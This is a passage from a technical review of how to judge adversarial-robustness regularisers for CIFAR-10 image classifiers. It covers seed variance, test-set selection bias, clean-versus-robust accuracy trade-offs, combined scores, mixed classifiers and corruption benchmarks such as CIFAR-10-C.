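Half a point is a reasonable guess for $s_r$ and $s_b$ under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Using that value, the table gives the smallest gain distinguishable from seed variation at the 95% level. For three or more runs, it uses the t-distribution to account for estimating the spread from so few runs.

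| Runs of each method | Standard error of the gain | Smallest clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (spread known from other work) | 0.71 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

By this criterion, the gains of 1.6 and 1.8 points that Fakorede and colleagues obtained from three runs are probably real. It would take about 25 runs of each method to establish a lead as small as the 0.28 points of RPAT++ over ReBAT at their best checkpoints. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anything from half the measured one to six times as large.

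The invented pair with 600 images won and 450 lost looks less secure once training luck comes in. Its gain of 1.5 points had a standard error of 0.32 from the test images. Adding the 0.71 from a single run of each method gives

$$\sqrt{0.32^2+0.71^2}\approx0.78,$$

and the gain falls from 4.6 standard errors to 1.9. This sum is a little too cautious, because part of the difference between seeds on a finite test set is itself chance in the images. Even so, the image-by-image test answers a narrower question. It can show that this particular regularised network beats this particular baseline network, and a second pair could still come out differently.

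The two TRADES baselines that Kozyra and Reinert trained without augmentation are a real case of repeated training, though an ambiguous one:

| Unaugmented TRADES | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | SPSA (%) | AutoAttack gain with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 67.07 | 18.9 | 35.8 | +8.8 |
| Augmentation test | 67.2 | 22.0 | 33.0 | +7.4 |

The paper describes these as separate runs but doesn't report how many images the augmentation test used. If both networks were tested on the same images, the 3.1-point difference under AutoAttack comes mainly from training, and this recipe's seed variation is several times what the other papers report. If each was tested on a different 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, and the choice of images alone could explain the difference. The SPSA difference is in the opposite direction, but it is weak evidence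 because all six SPSA accuracies in the augmentation test are whole percentages, as they would be with a sample of only 100 images.

The gain was more consistent than the baseline. TASER led by more than seven points under AutoAttack in both unaugmented pairs, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The 8.7-point loss with flips and crops is also too large to dismiss, even though it comes from one pair.

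### Repeated selection on one test set

Intervals and significance tests assume that the researchers didn't pick the result because it was high. Suppose ten values of λ all produce equally robust models and each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of the ten measured accuracies will on average be about 0.8 points above the true value. A useless regulariser would then seem to gain about 0.8 points over a baseline trained once. Choosing the best of ten seeds or ten variants of the penalty has the same effect.

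A seed's advantage on one test set may disappear on new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites an experiment by Jordan (2023) in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. The paper's own correlations for certified robustness were 96.3% and 45.5%, so in that case good seeds often stayed good on other images. No comparable figure is available for AutoAttack accuracy, so a seed's advantage should be treated as luck until a second set of images confirms it.

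The remedy within one project is to choose λ, the checkpoint and the form of the penalty on held-out training images, then retrain the chosen model and the baseline with new seeds and run the test attacks once. Researchers who have already looked at test results should state how many configurations they tried.

Selection across projects is harder to correct. Hundreds of groups have developed defences and tested them on the same 10,000 images, and others copy the methods that scored well. A regulariser built on one of these methods is therefore partly selected for its score on those images, even if its inventors never tuned anything on the test set. The same is often true of the baseline, which reduces the bias in a matched comparison, but a gain of a few tenths of a point should still be checked on a second dataset or a new set of images before anyone relies on it.

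## How should lost clean accuracy be weighed against gained robustness?

Researchers should compare two methods over a range of coefficients, not at one setting each. A larger coefficient usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so a single pair of numbers depends on the chosen coefficient as well as on how good the method is. If a regularised model's robust accuracy is 3 points higher than its baseline's but its clean accuracy is 2 points lower, the baseline might have matched both numbers with a larger coefficient of its own.

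### A published sweep

Zhang and colleagues used 20-step PGD to attack the ten ResNet-18 models in their TRADES sweep. The table shows seven of them. Its last column is the rise in robust accuracy from the row above divided by the fall in clean accuracy.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
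| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice little clean accuracy, but each further point sacrifices steadily more. AutoAttack would probably lower all the robust figures, and the last rise, of 0.39 points, is small enough to be partly chance. The trade-off also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy by 4.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

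A better network can improve the whole trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a weight of 6, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy under the same attack. The ResNet-18 with a weight of 2 had almost the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 8.4 points lower.

### Dominance and the frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and robust accuracy and better in at least one. The frontier of a group of models is the set of models that no other model in the group dominates.

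On RobustBench, the AWP network trained without extra images (85.36% clean, 56.17% robust) dominates the TRADES network of the same architecture (84.92%, 53.08%). LLR (86.28%, 52.84%) is 1.36 points ahead of TRADES in clean accuracy but 0.24 points behind in robust accuracy, so neither dominates the other.

That second comparison is fragile because the 0.24-point difference is only 24 images, well within chance. TRADES was also tested at a slightly smaller attack radius. Correcting for this by a third of a point, as estimated earlier for another network, would lower its robust accuracy to about 52.75%, and LLR would then be better on both clean and robust accuracy. The regulariser still might not be the reason, because LLR used a WideResNet-40-8 and TRADES a WideResNet-34-10.

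Only three of the 99 leaderboard entries are on the frontier if robust accuracy means the best known value. One is the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues (93.68% clean accuracy, 73.71% robust accuracy). The other two, MixedNUTS (95.19%, 69.71%) and adaptive smoothing (95.23%, 68.06%), each combine a robust network with an undefended one. This frontier is useful for choosing a classifier but little help in judging a regulariser, since the entries differ in architecture and training images.

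### How to compare two methods

To test a regulariser, researchers need one curve for each method, with everything else matched:

1. Choose a range of coefficients for each method, with the same number of training runs. The range should be wide enough for the two curves to overlap in clean accuracy.
2. Train a model at each coefficient and choose its checkpoint on held-out images.
3. Measure clean and robust accuracy for every model. A quick attack is enough to find the interesting region, but the models that decide the comparison need the full evaluation.
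4. Plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy and mark the models that another model trained with the same method dominates.
5. Read off the difference in robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy, and the difference in clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy.
6. Repeat the models nearest to those readings with new seeds.

Suppose a new regulariser gives a ResNet-18 with 84.5% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy, measured exactly as in the TRADES sweep. Its robust accuracy is 5.3 points higher than that of TRADES with a weight of 1, and its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower. Raising the TRADES weight also increases robustness. Linear interpolation between the TRADES models at weights 2 and 3 gives 49.0% robust accuracy at 84.5% clean accuracy, so the new model's gain at equal clean accuracy is only 1.0 point. At 50.0% robust accuracy, interpolation between weights 3 and 4 gives 83.3% clean accuracy,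 which is 1.2 points below the new model.

The straight line is a fair standard because anyone can reach it by picking one of the two TRADES models at random for each image. On average, this gives the clean accuracy of a point on the line and at least that point's robust accuracy.

Plain PGD training has no coefficient to sweep, so researchers have to vary something else, such as the training radius. Increasing the radius can be a poor trade. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, raising it from 8/255 to 10/255 during ReBAT training lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% at the best checkpoint, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.19 points.

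Another option is to change how often training uses unmodified images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) doubles the sampling weight of these images for two networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.08 → 92.77 | 43.45 → 44.85 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.19 → 94.56 | 48.27 → 46.63 |

On the larger network, one setting gives higher clean accuracy and the other gives more robustness, but on the ResNet-18 the second setting is better on both. A ResNet-18 baseline tested only at the first setting would have been needlessly weak on both measures. The differences are small enough that new seeds might change them, and a sweep on one network cannot replace a sweep on another.

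Many papers report only one pair of clean and robust accuracies per network. When Wang replaced the last layer of four robust CIFAR-10 networks, each gained robust accuracy but lost 1.1 to 2.5 points of clean accuracy. They gained between 1.1 and 2.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, about the same ratio as TRADES gets on a ResNet-18 when its weight increases from 1 to 3. The networks and attacks differ too much to show which method is better, but without results across a range of coefficients, readers can't rule out that adjusting an existing one would have worked as well.

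### Natural and boundary error

The split of errors in the TRADES paper also shows where a gain comes from. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, boundary error is the share that it gets wrong only under attack, and robust error is their sum:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

In measured figures, natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples, the measured boundary error is a lower bound. RobustBench's figures give:

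| Model | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 5.22 | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86 | 43.10 | 55.96 |
| TRADES | 15.08 | 31.84 | 46.92 |
| LLR | 13.72 | 33.44 | 47.16 |
| Verified five-layer network | 55.27 | 12.09 | 67.36 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.32 | 19.97 | 26.29 |

TRADES has 11.26 points less boundary error than the network of Mądry and colleagues but 2.22 points more natural error, a net gain of 9.04 points.

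Low boundary error is not necessarily good, because a classifier can achieve it by misclassifying more images before any attack. The verified network, which comes with a proof of robustness for many images, has the lowest boundary error in the table because it gets more than half of the images wrong without an attack. A regulariser can also lower boundary error by raising natural error. When Kozyra and Reinert added TASER to TRADES with flips, boundary error fell by 8.2 points, but natural error rose by 6.9 points, which offset most of the reduction.

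### What combined scores assume

Some papers reduce clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $a$ to one score. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports two. "Mean" is the plain average, and the values of "NRR" match the harmonic mean, $2ca/(c+a)$. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders:

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
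| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 | 47.39 | 0 |
| Verified five-layer network | 44.73 | 32.64 | 38.69 | 37.74 |

The plain average of clean and robust accuracy can rank a network with zero robust accuracy above one with some robustness. The harmonic mean ranks that network last, because the score is zero whenever either accuracy is zero.

Both scores contain a judgement about how much robustness is worth. A weighted average makes the judgement visible:

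$$U=(1-w)\,c+w\,a.$$

If all mistakes are equally bad, $U$ is the accuracy a user would see when a share $w$ of the images comes from an attacker at full strength. The plain average corresponds to $w=1/2$. RobustBench ranks its entries by robust accuracy alone, which corresponds to $w=1$.

Giving up $\Delta c$ points of clean accuracy for $\Delta a$ points of robust accuracy pays off only when $w$ is larger than $\Delta c/(\Delta c+\Delta a)$. This break-even share is easy to calculate and helps readers more than a combined score does:

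| Change | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, weight 1 to 6 | 3.72 | 7.47 | 33% |
| TRADES on ResNet-18, weight 4 to 5 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 75% |
| Adding TASER to TRADES with flips | 6.9 | 1.3 | 84% |
| LLR to TRADES | 1.36 | 0.24 | 85% |

A user for whom a successful attack is worse than an ordinary mistake can adjust these shares. If a successful attack is ten times as bad, the 33% in the first row falls to about 5%.

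The harmonic mean of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $a$ does not trade one for the other at a fixed rate. A small gain in robust accuracy raises the mean as much as a gain $(c/a)^2$ times as large in clean accuracy. For ReBAT, with 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy, the rate is 2.6 to 1. For a model with 80% and 40%, it would be 4 to 1. The user and the attacker are the same in both cases, so the rate is hard to justify as a measure of what robustness is worth.

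The choice of score also affects which coefficient looks best. In the TRADES sweep, the plain average is highest at a coefficient of 3, the harmonic mean at 4, and robust accuracy at 5. Researchers who select a coefficient by a combined score should choose the score before looking at the results and state which one they used.

Bunzel refuses to combine clean and robust accuracy because any single number hides information, and asks researchers to also report the clean accuracy of an undefended model. A regulariser that loses no clean accuracy relative to an adversarially trained baseline still has the baseline's own loss relative to an undefended model. Across 96 CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of an undefended network with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel had to use a similar architecture for 55 of them, but the average gap for the 41 exact matches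 is close, at 7.92 points.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers sometimes excuse lost clean accuracy as an unavoidable consequence of robustness. The best-known argument for this is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which constructs a classification problem with one fairly reliable feature and many weakly predictive ones. A classifier gets the highest clean accuracy by adding up the weak features, but a small perturbation can reverse all of them at once. A robust classifier has to rely on the single reliable feature instead, which gives lower clean accuracy.

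Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between two classes in intervals of length ε. The perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

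The example works because a change within the radius alters the true label. Researchers chose the usual CIFAR-10 radii to prevent that. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues argued that images of different classes in common image datasets are more than 2ε apart. A classifier that gives every point the label of its nearest image would then be correct for all those images and for every change of up to ε, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle on such data.

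This argument proves that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't show that training can find it. The construction also needs the labels of the test images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the training set gets about 35% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images right.

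Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), attributed the tradeoff to having too few training examples. Training on perturbed examples can raise clean error even when a model exists that is both accurate and robust, and extra unlabelled examples can reduce the damage. The leaderboard results are consistent with this. Training the WideResNet-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* with extra images made it more robust and also raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

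Recent papers still disagree about whether the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is inherent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it inherent and says that adversarial training always lowers clean accuracy compared with standard training, yet it also cites theoretical doubts and aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) ties the trade-off to the features a model learns and credits unlabelled data with improving it. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) questions whether the loss is intrinsic and cites Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers need to be more complex than the networks people train.

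The 2025 experiments in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* are weak evidence that better training can still improve clean and robust accuracy together. At the best checkpoints, RPAT++ beats ReBAT by 0.54 points in clean accuracy and also leads under AutoAttack, though the AutoAttack lead is small enough to be chance.

Bunzel's survey supports the view that robust models lose clean accuracy, at least in current practice. None of the 186 robust models matches the clean accuracy of the best undefended one, and only two exceed that of the undefended model with the same architecture, both by 0.4 points or less. But results from existing models can't prove that the loss is unavoidable, and its size has changed with data and architecture. A paper that calls its own loss unavoidable therefore needs a curve showing that the baseline loses as much clean accuracy at the same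 robustness.

### Mixing a standard and a robust network

Anyone with a robust network can trade some of its robustness for clean accuracy without retraining it, by averaging its output with that of an undefended network. Write $g(x)$ for the probabilities from the undefended network and $h(x)$ for those from the robust one. The mixed classifier uses

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1.$$

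This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. When the robust network misclassifies an unmodified image, its confidence is usually low, so the undefended network can correct the error. Under attack, the undefended network may assign probability 1 to a wrong label, but with α = 0.8 this adds only 0.2 to that label's probability in the mixture. The mixture therefore stays correct if the robust network's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for any other label by more than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

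Adaptive smoothing uses a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, to set α for each image. Bai and colleagues note that such detectors work against the kinds of attack they were trained on but not necessarily against others, so testing with adaptive attacks is especially important here.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network. It keeps α fixed and transforms the robust network's logits so that confident predictions become more confident and uncertain ones less confident. Searching 512 combinations of the transformation's three parameters takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but this follows a slower attack on a sample of images.

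The next table compares each mixture with its parts. RobustBench describes the robust half of adaptive smoothing as a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Only one network on the leaderboard fits that description, so the table includes it on the assumption that it is the same network.

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
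| ResNet-152, undefended | 98.50 | 0.00 | 232.3 | 30.00 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, robust | 93.27 | 71.07 | 267.2 | 121.02 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 499.5 | 151.02 |
| WideResNet-70-16, robust | 93.25 | 70.69 | about 267 | 77.56 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | 566.9 | 117.31 |

MixedNUTS gains 1.92 points of clean accuracy over its robust half and loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy, so it is the better choice if fewer than about 59% of images come from an attacker. Adaptive smoothing gains 1.98 points and loses 2.63. MixedNUTS does much better than choosing at random between its two halves, which would guarantee only about 45% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy of 95.19%.

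At inference, MixedNUTS uses 25% more computation per image than its robust classifier alone and almost twice the memory for parameters. Adaptive smoothing uses about 51% more computation and slightly more than twice the parameters.

Any paper that claims a better trade-off should include a mixed baseline. Suppose a regulariser raises clean accuracy by 2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.5. Mixing the unregularised baseline with an undefended network might achieve the same result without a new training method. To check, researchers should set the mixing weight α on held-out images so that the mixture matches the regularised model's clean accuracy, then compare robust accuracy. If the regularised model is more robust, it has the better trade-off and also needs less computation to run. If it is less robust, the regulariser may still be useful for applications that cannot run two networks.

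The undefended models in the mixtures must be comparable too. The ResNet-152 used here reaches 98.50% clean accuracy partly because it was pre-trained on a large dataset. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench reaches 94.78%, so a mixture that uses it has much less clean accuracy to gain. The regularised model itself is also worth testing in a mixture, because a penalty that makes a network less confident in its correct predictions could make it work poorly there.

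A mixture can look more robust than it is, because its transformation can block the gradients an attack needs. On CIFAR-100, the MixedNUTS model kept 42.97% accuracy against an attack that used gradients through the full transformation, and 41.80% against one that partly bypassed it. The mixture's robust network scored 42.67%, so the first attack alone would have made the mixture look more robust than the network it depends on.

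### Losses that an average hides

Two models with the same average robust accuracy can fail on very different images. Suppose a baseline has 50% robust accuracy in every CIFAR-10 class, and a regulariser raises it to 55% in eight classes but lowers it to 40% for cats and dogs. The average rises to 52%, but an attacker who can choose which class to attack now succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%.

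Reports should therefore give clean and robust accuracy for each class and for both models. RobustBench lists only averages, but it also collects the trained weights, so anyone can calculate the per-class accuracies for most entries. With 1,000 test images per class, these figures are uncertain by about 3 points either way, and the lowest of the ten will tend to be too low by chance. To check whether a regulariser harms one class, researchers should identify the class on held-out images and then measure its accuracy on the test set.

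A drop in clean accuracy can also understate the number of new mistakes, because corrections offset them. If a regularised model corrects 300 of the baseline's mistakes on 10,000 unmodified images and makes 500 new ones, accuracy falls by 2 points, but 5% of the images have gone from right to wrong. Someone replacing a working classifier will notice those 500 first, and reporting both counts takes one line.

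## Do gains at one norm and radius hold for other perturbations?

Gains at one norm and radius do not automatically hold for other perturbations. A gain at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is evidence about one set of changes to one dataset. The same regulariser may have no effect or do harm at another radius, in another norm or on blurred photographs, so any wider claim needs its own tests.

### Other radii and other norms

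A model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so if it is 50% at 8/255, it is at least 50% at 4/255. A gain in robust accuracy, however, can rise or fall with the radius. At radius zero it is the change in clean accuracy, which is often negative. When Kozyra and Reinert added TASER to TRADES with flips, the measured gain was −6.9 points at radius zero and +1.3 at 8/255. The two models' robustness curves must cross somewhere in between, and the penalty reduced accuracy at radii below the crossing point. These two measurements don't determine the gain at 12/255.

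On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 each allow changes that the other rules out. An ℓ∞ attacker can move all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255, which is an ℓ2 change of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 attacker can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ attacker can. Perfect robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 would therefore guarantee robustness only to ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes of up to 0.031.

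A linear score $w^\top x$ shows how a model can gain in one norm and lose in another. The most that an attacker can lower the score is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ within an ℓ∞ radius $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ within an ℓ2 radius and $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$ within an ℓ1 radius. Take two scores, one with small weights on every pixel value and one with a single large weight:

| Weights | Largest fall, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Largest fall, ℓ2 0.5 | Largest fall, ℓ1 1 |
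|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| One weight of 3 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the correct label leads by 0.4, the first score fails only under the ℓ∞ attack, while the second fails only under the other two. A penalty that pushed a network from the first type towards the second would show a clear gain on the ℓ∞ leaderboard while making the network easier to fool with a few large changes. Real networks are less extreme, but an ℓ∞ evaluation would not reveal the shift.

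### Unforeseen attacks

Some attacks don't fit any norm. StAdv bends the image by shifting pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv applies one smooth function to all of an image's colours. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, adversarially trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 against each combination of these two and an ordinary ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Models trained against StAdv remained very vulnerable to the other two attacks, whereas robustness carried over better between ReColorAdv and the ℓ∞ attack. Even the network trained against all three at once labelled only 3.6% of images correctly when the attacker combined them.

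Could a regulariser help against attacks that nobody trained for? Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a reason to think so. They call the changes used in training the source threat model and the wider set available to the attacker the target. For a network whose last layer acts on features $h(x)$, they define the variation over a set of changes $N$ as

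$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

Variation is the greatest distance in feature space between two permitted versions of the same image, averaged over images. Moving from the source attacks used in training to the target attacks provably raises the worst-case loss by at most a constant times the variation over the target. The target is unknown during training, so the penalty lowers the variation over the source instead. This helps only if the two variations are linked. The theory assumes they are, but the link could fail for a quite different kind of attack.

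In their experiments, the penalty can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also added it to perceptual adversarial training, which measures the size of a change to an image by its effect on a network's internal features instead of on pixel values. This improved accuracy against perceptual attacks by 21%.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) use a simpler penalty, the largest ℓ2 distance between the logits of a clean image and those of a perturbed copy. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus a term for sampling error, even if neither attack includes the other. In a harder test than the earlier study's, they trained a WideResNet-28-10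 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against one attack, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appeared.

Fine-tuning against a new attack usually reduces robustness to the old ones. Models are therefore scored by union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every known attack. With the penalty, union accuracy over ℓ2, StAdv and recolouring attacks was 5.48 points higher than without it. Random noise was a substitute that took less compute during the first stage of training, but it didn't preserve robustness during fine-tuning, where the full penalty raised union accuracy by up to 7.85 points. The penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing, whose apparent gains came partly from masked gradients, so the same checks on logit scale and step size should be applied to these results.

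Croce and colleagues recount that Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for evaluating defences under threat models that they were not trained for. The criticism is fair when someone uses such a result to call an ℓ∞ defence broken, but it does not apply when a paper claims robustness in general, because that claim covers the other attacks.

### CIFAR-10-C and corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and other test sets for non-adversarial changes such as blur, noise and fog. They use 15 corruption types from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, so every test image appears in 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does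 to report it, because the benchmark measures performance on corruptions the model hasn't seen in training.

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let "ref" mark the same quantity for a reference model. The corruption error and its relative version are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

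Averaging each formula over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. The reference on ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a network from 2012. In mCE, dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for difficulty, because fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does and would otherwise dominate the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the plain average error. Relative mCE compares the model's increase in error under corruption with AlexNet's, so a score above 100% means that the model loses more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does.

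mCE and relative mCE can disagree. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error on ImageNet fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%. Relative mCE didn't improve, and Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as a sign that robustness had declined. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall.

A report should state which version it uses and where the reference figures come from. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers have processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and it gives the plain average error alongside mCE. Papers on CIFAR-10-C can report average accuracy over all 75 conditions, as RobustBench does.

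Accuracy on corrupted images is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas robust accuracy is the worst case over changes designed to fool it. Doing well on one is weak evidence of doing well on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated, made predictions much more stable under common perturbations.

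The reverse failure occurs too. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) applied ordinary noise and blur to patches of each image, which a program chose to fool one of three undefended networks. It then tested the ten models that RobustBench ranked highest on CIFAR-10-C with these images. The overall amount of change was roughly the same as in CIFAR-10-C or smaller, but in most cases the images lowered accuracy more, sometimes by more than twice as much.

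### The corruption results in the TASER paper

Kozyra and Reinert mainly tested robustness to corruption rather than attacks. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with crops and flips, both without a penalty and with each of several penalties, and averaged the results over three seeds. The isotropic penalty is the Jacobian penalty. TNAR uses a generative model to estimate the surface on which typical images lie, then penalises changes in the prediction both along that surface and away from it.

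The last two columns apply the formulas above to the pooled averages, with the unregularised network as the reference. Their values are approximate because mCE averages a separate ratio for each corruption.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Corrupted error relative to no penalty | Drop relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.30 | 73.36 | 15.9 | 100% | 100% |
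| Spectral | 92.72 | 77.36 | 15.4 | 85% | 96% |
| Isotropic | 92.03 | 81.39 | 10.6 | 70% | 67% |
| TNAR | 92.98 | 81.05 | 11.9 | 71% | 75% |
| TASERLight | 92.14 | 79.86 | 12.3 | 76% | 77% |
| TASER | 92.21 | 81.78 | 10.4 | 68% | 65% |
| Isotropic and TASER | 91.68 | 82.87 | 8.8 | 64% | 55% |

The spectral penalty raises accuracy on corrupted images by 4.0 points, but it also raises clean accuracy by 3.4 points, so the drop from clean to corrupted images barely changes. Most of the gain therefore comes from better classification overall rather than greater robustness to corruption. Isotropic regularisation raises clean accuracy by less but cuts the drop by a third.

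All six penalised networks beat the unregularised one by 2.4 to 3.7 points on clean images. The unregularised network may therefore have had too little ordinary regularisation, and Kozyra and Reinert's description of these runs mentions no weight decay. On corrupted images, TASER leads the isotropic penalty by 0.39 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to show a real difference. The combination leads by more, but it applies both penalties at full strength. Kozyra and Reinert chose each coefficient by clean validation accuracy, so a stronger isotropic penalty might also have given up a little clean accuracy for better results on corrupted images.

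### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the same idea into a general measure. More accurate models usually do better on shifted test sets too, so they first fit a trend, $\beta$, that predicts accuracy on shifted images from clean accuracy for models without any robustness method. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that prediction:

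$$\text{effective robustness}=a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{clean}}).$$

They also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a model. A useful method should improve both measures. Few of the 204 models they examined did so, and none had large values of both.

Relative robustness is easy to read from the TASER results. It is positive for every penalty, from 4.0 points for the spectral penalty to 9.5 for the combination. Effective robustness needs the trend, and a single unregularised network can't supply one. Two simple guesses show how much depends on it:

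| Assumed trend | Effective robustness, spectral | Effective robustness, isotropic |
|---|---|---|
| Each clean point brings one corrupted point | +0.6 | +5.3 |
| Corrupted error shrinks in proportion to clean error | −4.5 | +1.2 |

The isotropic penalty shows a gain under both guesses, but whether the spectral penalty shows a gain or a loss depends on the guess. Training a few unregularised networks of different widths or for different lengths of time would show which guess is right. This would take little compute because none of these networks needs an attack during training.

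Results for adversarially trained models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Croce and colleagues tested the models in their collection on CIFAR-10-C and two other shifted versions of CIFAR-10. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on the shifted images, and models trained for ℓ2 robustness did especially well on CIFAR-10-C. They add that higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy, which would by itself produce some of the correlation.

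### What a smoothness bound can certify

Smoothness regularisers can, in principle, provide stronger evidence. If we know a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change, we can calculate a radius within which the predicted label cannot change.

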